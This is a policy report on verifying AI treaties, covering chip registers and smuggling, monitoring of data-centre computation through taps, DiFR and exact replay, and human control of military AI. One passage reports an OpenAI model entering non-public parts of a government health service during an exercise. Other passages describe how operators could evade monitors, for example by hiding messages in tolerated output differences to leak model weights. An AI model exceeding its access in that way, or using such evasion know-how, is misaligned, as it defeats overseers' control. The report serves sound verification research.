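None of them gives a maximum size for a secret data centre. Scher and Thiergart come closest, saying that searching for data centres may work if only those with more than 50,000 chips have to be found. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that a developer can spread a training run over many sites with almost no loss of speed. On that assumption, 10,000 chips could sit in twenty buildings of 500 each. Each building would draw 0.7 megawatts, and no satellite could tell it from an ordinary office block. If spreading the chips out halved their speed, the 289-day run would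 take 579 days. Using twenty sites would also require more staff, who might reveal the project. The most important technical question in deciding how small a site inspectors must visit is therefore how much speed a training run loses when it is spread out.

The disagreement about timing is smaller than it looks. When Harack and colleagues say that states cannot verify rules on data centres today, they mean rules about what the chips compute, which is harder to verify than how many there are. Scher and Thiergart's "at once" refers only to counting chips. The two years they gave for secure hardware have now passed. Nvidia's software has become available in that time, but chips that can protect secrets from a hostile government have not.

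The reports are also less independent than their three separate institutions suggest. Scher and Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, both contributed to the Oxford report. MIRI believes that powerful AI built under current conditions would probably kill everyone, so it has a strong reason to hope that governments can verify a halt. This makes MIRI more convincing when it reports that most of the methods it covers need years of research.

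### Chips sold before the register

A register started today would have a large gap, because Scher and Thiergart write that millions of AI chips already exist and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. Manufacturers' sales records would help, but if they showed five million chips in a country and were accurate to within 2 per cent, 100,000 chips could be missing without anyone noticing. That many would be enough for the 29-day run. The IAEA has the same difficulty with plutonium at large plants.

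A hidden stock of chips can become more capable over time, even as some of the chips fail. Suppose 10 per cent of a hidden stock of 10,000 chips fails every year, while algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After three years about 7,300 chips are left, but they can train the equivalent of a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today in 15 days instead of 289. An agreement that also slowed research on algorithms would weaken this effect, though research is even harder to verify than chips.

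The best time to find old chips is therefore at the start, when owners may still have a reason to declare them:

> Each party shall register every AI chip on its territory by 1 June, whoever owns it and however it arrived. No party shall penalise anyone for a chip registered by that date. A party shall forfeit part of its deposit for any unregistered chip found on its territory after that date.

A Chinese company that registered smuggled American chips would be giving the United States evidence against its suppliers. Without an amnesty, companies would keep those chips off the register, and inspectors could not tell them from chips in a secret military cluster. But an amnesty would require the United States to let some smugglers go unpunished.

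### Smuggled chips and chips made at home

Smuggling is hard to measure but clearly large enough to matter. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Restricted Nvidia B300 chips were later found in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. On 1 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of its chips had been smuggled into China, but said the company had never knowingly sold to a smuggler, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

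The office of Senator Mike Rounds, cited by Mangalorean, says that reports have identified at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, eight deals of that size would buy about 27,000 chips, enough to complete the banned run in 108 days. The buyers were probably scattered, so a government would first have to bring the chips together or link them. But the count leaves out any networks that have not been detected.

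Legal sales are much larger. The US government approved the export of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records described in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). These chips may not all have been delivered, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping its H200 chips to China. If they had all arrived, losing track of little more than 1 per cent would be enough for a hidden cluster of 10,000. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would appear on Malaysia's register, which doesn't settle who is responsible for their use.

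Domestically made chips never pass through customs, and neither American export law nor Nvidia's software applies to them. But they are weaker, so matching an American cluster takes more of them, and a larger cluster is harder to hide. By McGuire's ratio, it would take 50,000 Huawei chips to match 10,000 of the best American ones. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking EUV machines could prevent secret production of advanced chips for years, but Chinese factories already make Huawei's chips with an older kind of lithography, which this tracking would miss. Export controls may add to the problem. Huang argues that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market to grow and improve in. When customers switch to Huawei, their purchases also no longer appear in foreign companies' sales records.

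Inspectors would therefore need to enter the factories, where output depends on what share of the chips work. Suppose a factory starts a million chips in a year and reports that 40 per cent passed their tests, when the true figure is 45 per cent. It can then ship 50,000 working chips that it reported as rejects. An honest factory's share also varies from month to month, so a low figure doesn't prove that the factory is lying. The safest rule is the one for dead chips in a data centre, under which the factory keeps every reject until an inspector has counted it and watched it being destroyed.

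## Verifying what AI chips are being used for

A country that has declared all its AI chips could still use them to train a banned model. To rule that out, inspectors need evidence of what the chips computed. That evidence includes customers' data and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which no company or government wants to show a rival.

### Three claims

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. After the request, the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design published a post, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which gives three examples of claims that inspectors might check.

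| Claim | What inspectors have to establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| These chips only run finished models (inference). | Nothing on them is changing a model's weights. | Inference can produce material for training elsewhere. |
| The model in use is the one that passed its tests. | The recorded outputs come from the approved weights. | A slightly altered copy gives mostly the same outputs. |
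| Training follows the declared code and data. | Repeating the training steps gives the declared model. | Training may involve a whole cluster at once. |

Cabling can help verify the first claim. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside. Training a model across several groups normally requires exchanging corrections to its weights after every step. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes. Answering questions takes far less traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) assume in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that a chip produces 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second and that each takes about 200 bytes to send. At that rate, 128 chips send 51 megabytes a second. A cable with just that capacity would need more than an hour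 to carry the corrections for one training step, and a large run has many thousands of steps.

The slow cable doesn't stop a group from training a small model by itself or running inference that supports training elsewhere. Developers now train models partly on answers that the models generated and software graded, and generating those answers is inference. A drafter who wants to forbid this use of inference has to include it in the definition of training.

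### One data centre, step by step

For the other two claims, inspectors have to check actual pieces of work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya for MIRI, proposes a way to do this without showing them the work. The data centre first divides its chips into closed groups, so that everything entering or leaving a group passes through a monitored cable. The procedure for one customer's question then runs as follows.

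1. The question arrives through the cable and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap copies the traffic and calculates a fingerprint (or hash) of each block. Changing any part of the block would change this short number, but nobody can work back from the number to the block.
2. The fingerprints go to the inspectors, while the traffic itself stays in the building. The operator receives a copy of everything the tap sends out and recalculates the fingerprints, to make sure that no secrets are leaving with them.
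3. The operator stores the traffic and declares what work it belonged to.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random. The operator must put the matching traffic, the model and its settings into a small, sealed cluster inside the data centre.
5. The cluster confirms that the traffic matches the fingerprints, repeats the computation and compares the result with the recorded answer. It reports little more than a pass or a fail.

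The operator can't change its records after learning which ones will be checked, because the inspectors already hold fingerprints of them. By Cankaya and colleagues' figures, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that misreports one record in a thousand, however many records the data centre produces.

The draft distinguishes several ways to fail. If the operator can't produce the traffic, or the traffic doesn't match its fingerprint, it has failed outright. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the declaration may be false, but the equipment may also have malfunctioned. An agreement should treat the two differently:

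> The operator shall keep the traffic behind every fingerprint for two years and supply it within 24 hours of a request. If the operator cannot do so, the commission presumes a breach. If a repeated computation gives a different result, the commission shall order another run on different equipment before it makes a finding.

Taps on the outside cables make it hard to get the results of undeclared work out, though they don't prevent the chips from doing it. This is enough to defeat most secret training, because secretly getting ahead in AI is worth little if the new model can never leave the building. But a model kept inside could still do useful work and send out short messages, so the inspectors also need some of the supporting checks described below.

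### Why honest computations disagree

The comparison in the last step is difficult because the same model can give different answers to the same question even when nobody has cheated. Computers round numbers, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.004 and rounds this to 1.00. Adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 plus 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

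AI chips add up thousands of numbers in parallel groups. The grouping depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is how many requests the chip is processing together. Different groupings can give slightly different totals. A tiny difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model answered one question 1,000 times with its deliberate randomness switched off and gave 80 different answers.

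Their method, whose name stands for "divergence from reference", measures how far each recorded token is from the one the inspectors would have expected. A language model gives every possible next token a score $\ell$. The software adds random noise $g$, multiplied by a setting called the temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number, the seed. If the operator discloses the seed, the inspectors can recreate the noise exactly, and only rounding should separate their totals from the operator's. For a recorded token $r$ and the inspectors' own choice $v$, the divergence is

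$$\delta = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_r + T g_r)$$

If the tokens are the same, $\delta$ is zero. Suppose the inspectors' best token has a total of 9.31. If the operator recorded one with a total of 9.30, the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the recorded token has a total of 7.80, the gap is 1.51, and the operator probably did something else. A gap on one token is weak evidence, so the inspectors average the gaps over many tokens and compare the average with those from runs they know to be honest. The check also takes less computing time than the original work, because the model can process a finished answer all at once, often three to five times as fast as it wrote it.

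### What DiFR detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models, with about a million output tokens for each set-up. They introduced deviations that a provider might make to save money or by mistake. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, but more than 95 per cent often matched under minor deviations too, so the method needs long samples.

| Change from the declared set-up | Tokens needed, two smaller models | Larger model, with honest runs from mixed chips |
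|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 100–500 | Detected within a few thousand |
| Wrong seed | 100–500 | Detected within a few thousand |
| Working memory rounded to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 | Detected |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | At most a few thousand | Not reliably detected |

The researchers measured success by AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of honest from altered runs, calculated at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. For 4-bit weights the score passed 0.999 within 300 tokens, which does not mean that the method catches 99.9 per cent of cheats. The method failed in the bottom row because it accepted too many kinds of honest run. Including different chips widened the range of normal results until a small change fell within it. The method detected that change when the inspectors used the same chips and software as the operator, and a different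 way of combining the gaps also helped.

A second version of the method compares compressed samples of the model's internal calculations and can detect 4-bit weights from only two tokens. However, it shows only that the model could have processed the recorded text, not that the model generated it. An operator could write any text and then run the approved model over it to produce valid samples.

These results are good evidence for the second claim when an operator substitutes a clearly different model. They are weaker evidence when the operator has slightly retrained an approved model, perhaps to remove its safeguards, because none of the altered set-ups tested this. The false-alarm rate matters more between states than between a company and its supplier. At a rate of 1 per cent, a sample of 3,200 honest records would produce about 32 false alarms, and the inspectors would have to retest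 those records with more tokens before accusing anyone.

Tolerating small differences also gives an operator a way to send hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still get through when inspectors repeat the work with a known seed. That is very little for one conversation, but a data centre with 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They call this the worst case because it assumes that the operator controls every output.

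### Repeating the work exactly

The leak closes if the repetition gives exactly the same result. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary inference software can reproduce results exactly if the operator records the chip type, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the extra record is one whole number for each pass through the model. The exceptions were certain routines for compressed models, which add numbers in whatever order they arrive. An agreement could require operators to avoid these routines.

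The inspectors don't need the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip, and used it to reproduce a complete pass through a small model bit for bit. The program is slow, and nobody has shown that it works for models as large as those an agreement would cover. Still, exact repetition is preferable to a statistical test where it is feasible, because whether an honest operator passes would no longer depend on where the inspectors set the threshold.

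Another approach is to make the chips always add in the same order. Cankaya puts the loss of speed at about 20 per cent, while *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives 61.5 per cent for an early version and 34 per cent for a later one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal losses with its own software. The slowdown evidently depends on how much engineering has gone into the software.

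The best demonstration of the third claim is *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a small language model whose developers made every operation of its training exactly repeatable on different kinds of hardware and published a fingerprint for each step. Inspectors who had the code, the data and a saved copy of the model from one step could therefore repeat the next step and compare fingerprints. The core calculations ran several times slower than with standard software, and a developer in a race would be unlikely to accept that for a whole run. Repeating the training also confirms only that the declared code and data produced the model. If someone has planted examples in the data that teach the model to misbehave on a secret signal, the repeated training will reproduce that behavior.

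### Leaving no room for undeclared work

A memory wipe overwrites any hidden model on the operator's machines by filling their entire memory with new data. The inspectors send a random number, from which the machines calculate this data. The inspectors then ask for the contents of random locations and allow too little time for the machines to recalculate them or fetch them from elsewhere. Correct answers show that the memory held nothing else at that moment. The operator has to fill all the memory at once, since it could otherwise move the hidden model between disks. The inspectors can then watch the operator load the approved model.

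Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports tests on a hobby computer and on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. The firm corrected its first published results, which had left out part of the security requirement. Scaled up to one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, the corrected figures suggest that wiping the fast memory would take 43 minutes, but wiping the disks as well would take more than 24 hours. One test disk, advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second, averaged about 160. Amodo Design expects less than a gibibyte to escape the wipe, which is room for only a very small model. Wiping the disks often would be far too disruptive, so a monitored data centre might have to keep its storage separate from its chips.

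Power readings are less disruptive. If a group of chips uses much more electricity than its declared work would need, the operator probably hasn't declared all of the work. The readings may also help to distinguish training from inference. Cankaya's draft describes a demonstration in which an AI inspector used power, memory and temperature data to classify work as one or the other.

The chips could also keep the records themselves. Many can already block unapproved software from starting, or sign a statement of what they have loaded. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding processors that would issue "receipts" for each piece of work and combine them into a summary, such as how a model was trained, while keeping the details private. This would be convenient if both sides trusted the chips, but a Chinese inspector has little reason to trust a statement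 signed by an American chip in an American data centre.

### Six layers

Since each check has gaps, Baker and his co-authors propose six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, and that using several would protect against the failure of one.

| Layer | Strength | Gap | What could fill the gap |
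|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The most precise record of a chip's work | A rival may distrust the maker | Taps and meters that each side builds for itself |
| Network taps | Fit onto existing chips | Work that stays inside the building | Power readings and memory wipes |
| Power meters and other sensors, with repeated computations | Show whether declared work accounts for the total | Too imprecise for small violations | Fingerprints of individual pieces of work |
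| Whistleblower programmes | Ready now, and can reveal secret sites | Few people may know, and they may be loyal | Technical records that don't depend on loyalty |
| Staff interviews | Can expose inconsistent stories | Some people lie well | Comparison with the operator's declarations |
| National intelligence | Needs no consent | Hard to show to outsiders | An inspection at the place it points to |

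Together, the layers are more likely to catch a violation than adding their separate chances would suggest. If an engineer reports that one group of chips trained a banned model in March, inspectors can ask for the traffic behind the March fingerprints instead of sampling the whole year at random, and the operator must produce it or fail the check. The engineer's word alone might not have convinced anyone, and a random sample might have missed that group.

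But the layers can also fail together. If a tap, a power meter and a whistleblower programme each have a 60 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is 94 per cent. An undeclared data centre would have no tap or meter, so the chance of exposing a violation there would be only 60 per cent, from the whistleblower programme alone. The chip counts and factory inspections in the previous section are therefore still necessary, however good the monitoring inside declared sites becomes.

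The staff-based layers could start soon, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that determined states could probably get around the technical layers until research advances substantially.

### What exists in 2026

Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200 chips, the closest attempt so far at the complete procedure. It has published a progress report on the 17 engineering tasks this approach requires. According to *Fides*, an open-source project writing software for such taps, the report rates four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track. The weak points are mostly practical, such as protecting the cluster that repeats the work and making sure the taps are installed correctly.

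Nobody has yet tested the tap's complete design on hardware. Cankaya and colleagues' trial program handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other engineers have built devices that filter traffic at that speed, so closing the gap is probably a matter of engineering effort.

*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the start-up Lucid Computing, describes a different set of checks. The company plans to install two servers, each with eight H100 chips, in a government-funded research institute. The equipment is meant to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. It relies on power readings, a declaration of each job and signed statements from the chips, and does not keep the full traffic.

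The institute will also run the red team, which will try to defeat the equipment. Lucid Computing won't see the test plan in advance, and the two have agreed to publish the results even if the equipment fails. This is a much better test than a demonstration by the builder. The project is to last 18 months, so the red team's findings are not yet available.

One of its targets is to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent. An error of that size could hide only a small amount of work on 16 chips, but on 100,000 chips it could hide the work of 10,000, which in the previous section's example was enough to complete a banned training run in 289 days. Lucid Computing says that nobody has worked out how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that its system is not ready for a treaty.

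### Secrets, sabotage and cost

Governments will probably object first that inspectors could steal the model. Fingerprints don't reveal it, but the sealed cluster has to hold the weights to repeat the work. Scher and Thiergart call a cluster that both sides trust "a tall order". Cankaya replies that the two sides don't need to trust the same machine. The cluster would contain at least three separate computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. They all do the same work, and no result leaves the room unless they all produce it. The operator sees every outgoing message and retransmits it at fixed times, so the inspectors' computer can't hide information in the timing.

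This arrangement is clever, but Cankaya accepts that it leaves almost no tolerance for leaks, and it requires a state to put its best model in a room with its rival's computer. The parties could start with models whose weights are already public, so they could test the cluster with nothing to steal. Later, a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the computation was correct, might replace the room. One system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 3,200 proofs would take 30 chips about a day, which is practical, but the models that matter most are much larger and the proofs don't yet reproduce the chips' rounding.

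A manufacturer can also tamper with a chip in ways that even an electron microscope may miss. Cankaya and colleagues therefore rely on glass fibre splitters to copy the signals, which both sides can inspect because the splitters contain no electronics. Each side can then use its own processors to check the other's. The arrangement still needs guards, because it fails if someone adds an unmonitored cable or transmitter.

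Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the taps. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that tapping a data centre's connections to the outside world would add less than 0.01 per cent to its upfront cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Tapping the much faster connections inside, which inspectors may need to do to check training, is harder. The estimate also leaves out the cost of guards and sealed clusters. In the draft, Cankaya aims to keep the cost of the whole system below 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1 per cent.

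Finally, new training methods may make the rules obsolete. The slow cable around 128 chips would need more than an hour to carry the corrections for one training step, but if researchers reduced that traffic a thousandfold, it would need four seconds. Scher and Thiergart expect such advances to defeat many simple ways of telling training from inference. Repeating samples of the work is less vulnerable, because it checks the work itself instead of assuming how much traffic training needs. Stored records also help, because inspectors can check them again later, so a cheat would have to evade both today's software and whatever inspectors use next year. The treaty text should therefore define the forbidden work and leave the cable speeds, sample sizes and software to a technical annex that the commission can change by majority vote.

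## Verifying promises about military AI

On 20 November 2026, the day after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He called AI "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in three ways, which would allow different things.

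| Bessent's wording | An officer launches 500 drones, which then choose their own targets | An AI-run gun on a ship shoots down a missile by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Humans "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Breach | Breach |
| SI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Breach, if the attack is major | Allowed |
| No "major military operation" launched "without a human being involved" | Allowed | Allowed |

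The first version is probably stricter than either government intended, since navies have relied for decades on automatic guns against incoming missiles because sailors may react too slowly. The third version is so loose that it would allow a human to start a war and leave the rest to machines.

Neither government has published a text that would settle which version is right. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account, carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, but military decisions are not mentioned. American diplomats told UN talks in Geneva that week that the leaders had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, a weaker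 claim than that they had agreed on it, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. The understanding has only one of the six parts of a working condition, the promised act.

An earlier US–Chinese statement was narrower and clearer. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both the White House statement and an official Chinese summary included this point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The statement concerns one decision, which both governments already have strong reasons to leave to humans. It has no means of verification and doesn't cover an AI system that wrongly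 warns a president of incoming missiles.

### Why inspecting the weapon says little

Suppose A owns armed drones that can find targets on their own. In one mode, the drone sends a picture to an officer and waits for approval before firing, while in the other it fires without approval. The airframe, camera, chip and warhead are the same in both modes, so an inspector who takes the drone apart learns only that both are possible. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that a weapon's autonomy depends on what it does, not how it looks. Observers also disagree about whether such weapons are in use. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites experts who see no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, while activists cited in Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say that armed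 drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflict zones.

Inspectors could ask to see the software, but its owner could change it after they left, as Scharre and Lamberth warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). Random inspections of missile bases make cheating risky because moving warheads requires trucks and takes time. But A could leave every drone in the approval mode for years and then update the whole fleet on the night before a war. The breakout time would be a few hours, too short for any schedule of visits to detect the change.

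Finding the second, autonomous mode would not prove bad faith either. An honest A might keep it in reserve because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its officer, which makes a drone that has to wait for approval useless. Inspectors who studied the software closely would also learn how to deceive it. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is general, because the transparency needed to check an agreement can itself give one side a military advantage.

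### Procedures, demonstrations and sealed logs

Other checks look at how an army uses its weapons, or at features that a software update can't change.

| Check | What a suspicious rival learns | What the owner reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Published procedures | The official rule, and when it changes | Almost nothing |
| Demonstration | The weapon can wait for approval | How it behaves when jammed or deceived |
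| Sealed log, opened after an incident | Who approved an attack, and on what evidence | The intelligence behind that attack |
| Limits on number, range or location | How many weapons are within reach | Bases and stocks, many of them already visible to satellites |
| Incident report | The owner's account of a failure | A weakness in the weapon |

Published procedures are weak evidence of what a military does in practice, but changes to them are informative. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Trump ordered an update in June 2026, which the Pentagon had not released by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. If the new version drops that phrase, Beijing will be able to find out without espionage. China's defence ministry said in March that all relevant weapon systems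 must be under human control, as TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* reports, but that statement does not set out a procedure. As an easy first step, both militaries could publish who may approve an attack and give notice before changing that rule.

Demonstrations are more burdensome than they seem, and they are weaker evidence of compliance. Under New START, the United States and Russia showed each other bombers and launchers they had converted to no longer carry nuclear arms. Russia still complained in 2018 that some of the American conversions were reversible. A drone that waits for approval during a demonstration for foreign officers is far easier to change back so that it operates without approval.

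Sealed logs are the most promising way to check individual attacks. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann proposed a version in which the control station records what the officer saw, what the officer ordered and when. As in a monitored data centre, the owner keeps the record and a neutral body receives only a fingerprint of it, so the owner can't alter the record without being detected.

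The victim can also help check that the log is complete, because it knows where it was hit. Suppose A has made 1,000 attacks on B and left 5 per cent of them out of its log. If B picks 60 attacks at random from its own list and asks for the records, it has a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one gap. This assumes that B can tell who attacked it and that A still answers to the neutral body during a war, which seems unlikely. Logs would be more useful between powers that are not at war, for example after a drone fires on a patrol boat.

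Even a complete log might show only that somebody pressed a button. IANS cites a Washington Post report that the US military used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If one officer had reviewed them all without a break, each target would have received about a minute and a half. Ten officers would have had about 14 minutes for each. Humans are "involved" in both cases, so the log has to record the time spent as well as the approval. A cheat could also have software press the button, which is a reason to film the officer and let the commission interview them. A clause might read:

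> Each party shall record every attack by a weapon that can select targets, and shall send the commission the record's fingerprint within one hour. If the attack kills civilians or hits the other party's forces, the commission may open the record. If the record is missing or does not match its fingerprint, the commission presumes that no human approved the attack.

The number of fingerprints would show how busy A's forces were, but A could hide this by sending a fixed number every hour, using blanks to fill any gap. Protecting the intelligence in an opened record is harder. A form of managed access would let neutral officers read the record and publish only their answers to agreed questions, such as how old the newest photograph was.

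### The school in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the deaths at the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

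Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

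All these statements could be true. An old database might have listed the building as military, and the software might have repeated that entry, moved it up the target list or not used it at all. An officer might then have approved the strike without looking at a recent photograph. The damage would look the same in each case, so an investigator would need to know the date of the intelligence, what the software produced, what warnings were given and who received them, and how long the officer spent on the decision. If those records exist, the Pentagon controls access to them. Amodei's answer suggests that even a supplier may be unable to reconstruct what its model did, and Palantir's denial will carry little weight until someone independent has checked it.

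A promise to involve a human does not require that person to check anything, so if Amodei is right that a human made the final decision, the strike would have complied with all three of Bessent's versions.

### Limits that a rival can see

An agreement can also restrict the location and number of weapons rather than their software. If B's armed drones fly at 200 kilometres an hour and B keeps them 400 kilometres from the border, A has two hours' warning even if B changed their software overnight. A cap on their number would limit the damage if they all began choosing their own targets. However, both armies would also give up drones that a human controls at every moment. These limits work best for large aircraft and ships. Satellites could not have counted the small drones that Ukraine hid in trucks and used to attack air bases deep inside Russia in June 2025.

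The other side can also partly check compliance with a limit on targets. In a working paper described by ICRC (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting others to "military objectives by nature". Tanks and warships fit that description, while a school or factory can become a lawful target only through its use or similar circumstances, which a machine may misjudge. The other side can see what an attack destroyed without inspecting any software, but it would still need a log to tell whether a machine or an officer chose the target.

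### An alert channel without a threshold

Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Within days Xi visited Washington, and the White House announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the fact sheet did not define "incident". In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to "serious" incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

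A week later, public statements still specified no alert threshold, staffing or duty to act after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article reports that in June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. Washington would have had nothing to report if "serious" refers to harm done, but should have called if it refers to a model getting into a government's computers, even though these were not China's.

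The United States and the Soviet Union handled this better in 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons and risk a nuclear war, and to try to make the weapon harmless. An AI channel could likewise list events to report, such as a weapon firing without the approval it needed or an armed drone losing contact near the other side's forces.

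The duty to act afterwards also makes an alert more believable. Suppose an American drone fires on a Chinese ship, and Beijing thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. Washington would report an accident 90 per cent of the time, but it would also falsely claim one after 30 per cent of deliberate attacks. An alert would therefore raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50 to 75 per cent. If Washington also had to ground that type of drone for two days after an alert, it might falsely claim an accident after only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, and an alert would raise Beijing's estimate to about 95 per cent.

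Governments will hesitate to report failures if a report can cost them a deposit. As with smuggled chips, the agreement should penalise hidden incidents rather than reported ones. Governments also have to take each other's calls after an incident. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Two more years in Geneva

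The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, their expert group agreed on the elements of a possible instrument. According to IANS, citing the Washington Post, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day. They removed requirements that humans review military targets identified by AI and that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable". Human Rights Watch says the final text also omits earlier references to traceability, meaning the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a decision and who was responsible.

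These deletions matter for verification as well as for civilians. A demonstration reveals little about a weapon that may behave differently in battle, and without a duty of traceability, a state need not keep the records that a sealed log would contain. The text still requires human control and judgement. But in an unofficial United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate argues that each state should decide the forms and methods of that control. Turkey said on the record that human control and judgement does not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. If the text became a treaty on those readings, each state would certify its own compliance.

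An earlier draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), would also have been hard to verify. It would have let states keep weapons they cannot lawfully use, but only for training and developing countermeasures, and only in the minimum quantity necessary. The draft gave no number, and inspectors would first have had to work out which weapons the rule covered.

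The parties met again from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. Brazil and six other countries wanted to start negotiating binding rules, while the United States preferred non-binding guidelines, drafted over five years. IBTimes UK reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day. Press accounts conflict on France and Germany. IBTimes UK lists them among the countries calling for a timetable for binding rules, but Antena 3 says they opposed a binding law. Early on 21 November the conference agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group may recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

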